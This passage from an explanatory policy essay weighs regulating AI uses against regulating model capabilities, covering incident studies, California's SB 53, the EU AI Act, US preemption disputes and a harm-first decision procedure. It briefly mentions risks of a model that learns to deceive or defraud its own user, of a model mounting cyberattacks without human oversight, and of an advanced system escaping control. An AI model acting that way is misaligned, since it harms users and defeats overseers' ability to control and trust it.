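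Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the categories fitted. AI errors contributed to 89 of them. In 48 cases she could not tell whether someone had misused a model or built one for that purpose. Many incidents involved simple systems. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get, and its errors affected more than 19 percent of them. Neither the state nor the vendor noticed the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities".

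That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Hoffmann did not measure how capable each system was or calculate a correlation. She relied on the many incidents that involve single-purpose systems, but organisations have used such systems for longer and in more places. Capability may also have two strong, opposing effects that cancel out and look like one weak effect. A better model should make fewer errors, which would shrink the largest category, but it should also be more useful to people who misuse it. A sample of past incidents also cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened. The study does show that a rule limited to the most advanced models would miss much of the recorded harm.

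In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument. Whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud depends on what the sender does next, and the model drafting it doesn't have that information. A developer can therefore either make the model refuse many harmless requests or let many harmful ones through. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive, using tools such as email filters and browser warnings. The same reasoning supports placing duties on gatekeepers.

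They also oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread. If everyone depends on a few models, a flaw in one of them affects everyone. And if a restricted model leaked, society would have few other defences.

The essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as modest, but Anthropic's chief executive has since reported that AI generates about 90 percent of the company's code, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). This weakens the essay's forecast of slow change more than its point about context.

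Narayanan and Kapoor also question lists of risky sectors. They warn that calling all of insurance "high-risk" may be a mistake, because its tasks range from deciding claims to reading scanned forms.

### The case for regulating capabilities

A regulator can supervise a handful of developers much more easily than millions of users. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that computing power is fairly easy to measure and, for a given type of model, closely related to what the model can do. Because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a rule based on computing power also does not affect small companies. Regulators can anticipate some models by tracking who is buying the chips and energy, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains.

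Another reason to regulate capabilities is that some harms are irreversible. A casino can refund a customer and a court can cancel a debt, but no one can undo an epidemic. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Deterrence also fails for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

Some risks also arise before anyone uses the model. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users are unlikely to notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a use-based rule makes little sense when the AI may defraud its own user.

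The weak point is the evidence that such disasters are likely. Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of catastrophic risk are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude, so governments should not feed them into cost-benefit calculations. A regulator can partly avoid the problem by asking how likely a disaster would have to be for a rule to pay for itself:

break-even chance = C / (e × L)

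Here C is the yearly cost of the rule, L the loss from the disaster and e the share of the risk that the rule removes. With invented figures of $50 million, $100 billion and 50 percent, the threshold is 0.1 percent a year. The regulator then needs to decide only whether the yearly chance of the disaster is above or below one in a thousand. People whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred may still disagree, but they will know which question they disagree about.

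### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think both approaches target the wrong thing in regulating the most advanced AI. Computing power became a worse guide to capability in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. It was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would instead give companies a reason not to look for them.

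One proposal is to regulate any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI, estimated at five to ten US firms. The rules would cover the whole company, including how it guards technical secrets, vets employees and uses its own models. Banking law similarly covers the whole bank because, while a packaged drug seldom becomes more dangerous through what its maker does next, a bank's mistakes can make a safe account risky overnight.

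According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering one version of this idea, a self-regulatory body with legal powers. Every leading developer would have to follow its rules and could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a court. Critics expect such a body to stifle the industry or come under its control.

Regulating large developers would do little about weakly governed sectors. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave out narrow systems such as insurance claims software. A small group that adapted someone else's open model for hacking would also escape regulation, because it would spend far less than $1 billion.

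### Rules for developers now in force

California's SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents, sets thresholds for both models and companies. The model threshold is 10^26 training operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers above it with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

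The law does not set a safety standard, so a company with a weak safety framework complies as long as it follows that framework. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal rules, says that no US law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, one maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue, which would score 0 on the six-item scorecard.

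The European Union's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. All providers must document their models and summarise their training data, with some exceptions for open models. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

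These rules also have gaps. Kwon and Casper show that regulators know little about models that companies use only internally, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. California's law covers "extensive" internal use but does not define it, and the state receives summaries instead of test data.

The federal government has gone further while relying on less legislation. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order from June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of a model at the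 government's request.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to share information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the framework makes anyone safer.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs stronger justification: it acts before any harm has occurred, it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal process of government. Voluntary testing is mild by this standard, and they accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. The forced withdrawal in June arguably showed all three.

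### The EU's rules for uses

The EU AI Act also contains use-based rules. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The ban also covers systems that have this effect without the company intending it.

The ban does not mention gambling or addiction. It could still cover a bonus aimed at a gambler who is deep in debt, and a court might decide that a gambling disorder counts as a disability, but neither point is settled. The regulator would also have to show that the model exploited the vulnerability rather than just responding to past spending. That could be hard to prove without the company's records, as the example of the two invented DraftKings customers suggests.

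Gambling is also missing from the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit and insurance, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Six days before that date, a law postponing them to December 2027 took effect, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports.

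The same law added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Such bans suit tools that people build to do harm, because these tools have little legitimate use to protect.

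Broader use-based rules can cover too much. A Texas bill considered in early 2025 would have required impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who posted a job on social media might have needed an assessment, since an algorithm decides who sees the post.

### The dispute over state laws

US states passed almost 150 AI laws in 2025, out of more than 1,200 bills, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. The federal government has repeatedly tried to override such laws. A budget bill included a moratorium on them until the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025. In December President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

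On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

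GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains that the override would apply to state laws on AI development. The override therefore threatens SB 53 more directly than it does New York's proposed ban on AI-tailored gambling bonuses. The boundary between development and use could still cause lawsuits, since a casino that trains its own model is doing both.

The dispute was still open in early December 2026. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt to do so since the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can lead to lawsuits but does not repeal state laws. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork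 of state laws in place, though they could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Four cases under both approaches

The DraftKings model that ranked casino players by expected losses falls far below any capability threshold. Even if the company trained it on 10 million customer records with 1,000 pieces of data each, went through them 1,000 times and needed ten operations for each piece, training would have taken 10^14 operations, a trillionth of California's threshold. DraftKings would not count as a large AI developer either, so only a use-based rule can cover this model.

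SB 53 deals with catastrophes, so it doesn't address the false claim about beetroot in the supplement video, even though the video was made partly with Google's Veo 3 and Google is a large AI developer. Rules on advertising and on the platforms that carry it are a much better fit.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for regulating model capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

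This ability did not come from a regulatory gap in any one sector. Hacking is already a crime, and the possible targets include banks, hospitals and power companies, so a rule for one industry would have missed most of the danger. Anthropic could control who used the model and chose to do so, but SB 53 would hardly have forced it to. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not necessarily one that a criminal directs step by step.

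Later events support the advocates of downstream defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed. Restricting a model gives defenders time, but that time helps little if they cannot repair their software.

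Chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users don't fit neatly into either use-based or capability-based regulation. The harm depends on a particular use, and it doesn't require an especially capable model. But a few developers can reduce it for everyone by changing their models, and harm per conversation fell by an estimated half between 2024 and 2025. The number of firms that can fix a problem may therefore matter more than how capable the model is.

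### What cheaper and stronger models change

Training methods improve, so developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability. If the amount falls by a factor of k each year, an ability that now takes C operations will drop below a threshold T after

t = log(C / T) / log(k) years

Suppose, with invented figures, that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^27 operations today and that this requirement falls by a factor of k = 3 each year. It will drop below California's threshold of 10^26 in about 2.1 years, and a company could then build an equally dangerous model without triggering the law. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, many ordinary models will exceed the threshold. To account for some of this, SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

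A spending threshold has a similar weakness, because later companies can copy an ability for much less than the first one spent. But the biggest spenders will probably reach most new abilities first, so supervising them would give everyone else some warning. Kapoor and Narayanan put the lead over openly available models at no more than a few months.

Use-based rules do not go out of date in this way. A ban on bonuses based on predicted losses applies equally to a spreadsheet and to the most advanced model. But use-based rules are difficult to enforce. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. More people will be able to afford harmful uses, so regulators will have more offenders to find. Stronger models also increase the damage each offender can do, and a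 fine imposed after an attack on a hospital does little to remedy the harm.

Progress in AI therefore weakens both use-based and capability-based rules, but not equally for every harm. For catastrophic misuse, it makes capability-based rules more urgent but keeps them effective for less time. For consumer fraud, it mostly increases the need for gatekeepers that can block many sellers at once.

### Is there really a trade-off?

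Governments mostly don't have to choose between regulating uses and regulating model capabilities when they allocate money and staff. California's AI developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not license casinos or lenders. Assigning five specialists to supervise each of ten developers would take 50 people, whereas the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alone had about 1,700 employees before the attempts to cut it. Those attempts came from a political decision to regulate consumer finance less, and there is no sign that the money went to AI safety.

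Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that governments have few people who understand advanced AI and should not spread them thinly. A state with three such experts may have to decide whether they examine a casino's model or a developer's safety report. But much of the work of regulating uses requires other skills. For example, an investigator can trace a supplement seller's payments without knowing how a video generator works.

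Political attention is harder to divide, and the evidence on this is mixed. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would pair federal audits of developers with a freeze on state laws, strengthening one kind of oversight while weakening another. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses while its duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, but nothing suggests that one caused the other. The 1,200 state bills of 2025 covered deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI, so no one subject appears to have crowded out the rest.

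The clearest conflict is over openly available models. Kapoor and Narayanan want powerful AI to be widely available so that defenders can use it and no company controls it. People who fear that criminals will use such models, or that an advanced system could escape control, want access to them restricted. More staff or money would not resolve this disagreement, because releasing a model openly reduces one danger and worsens another.

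### A decision procedure

A government can choose by looking at the harm first and the technology second:

1. Check whether a rule already covers the harm. If it does, pay for enforcement before writing a new rule.
2. Describe the worst plausible single event. If it could kill more than 50 people or shut down an essential service, and nobody could undo the damage, require safeguards before release or internal use. The figure of 50 comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk.
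3. Count who could cause the harm now, and who could cause it in a year. Supervise them directly if there are fewer than about 20. If there are thousands, write a rule for the use and enforce it through gatekeepers.
4. Find out who can stop the harm at the lowest cost. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider, a principle that Curl and Rozenshtein include among their design factors.
5. Set a date to check whether the rule still catches what it was meant to catch.

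The fourth step often has no single answer because, as Reed and colleagues explain, no one party sees the whole risk. In those cases, lawmakers should split the duties. For example, they could require a developer to disclose known failures and a lender to test the model on its own customers.

| Harm | Worst single event | Can anyone undo it? | Who could cause it | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
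| Bonuses based on predicted losses | One customer's financial ruin or suicide | Only the financial loss | Licensed gambling companies | A licence condition that bans such offers |
| AI-made doctors | A patient abandons treatment | Sometimes | Thousands of sellers, many anonymous | Identity checks by advertising platforms |
| Bad chatbot responses about suicide | One user's death | No | A few large developers and some smaller ones | Required tests, and a right to sue |
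| Advanced hacking | Hospitals or power supplies fail | Only partly | A few developers at first, many groups within months | Early access for defenders, with deadlines for repairs |

The thresholds are judgements, and a government could reasonably set them elsewhere. The second step requires checks before release only to guard against events that could harm many people at once. A single death is also irreversible, but without that limit almost every medical or financial tool would need checks.

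The procedure helps least when thousands of people already have the ability to cause a catastrophe. By then it is too late to supervise developers, and punishing users after an attack is not enough. Governments can then only make the attack harder to complete, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing the software that hospitals and power companies depend on. That work takes years, so governments have to start it while only a few companies have the ability.
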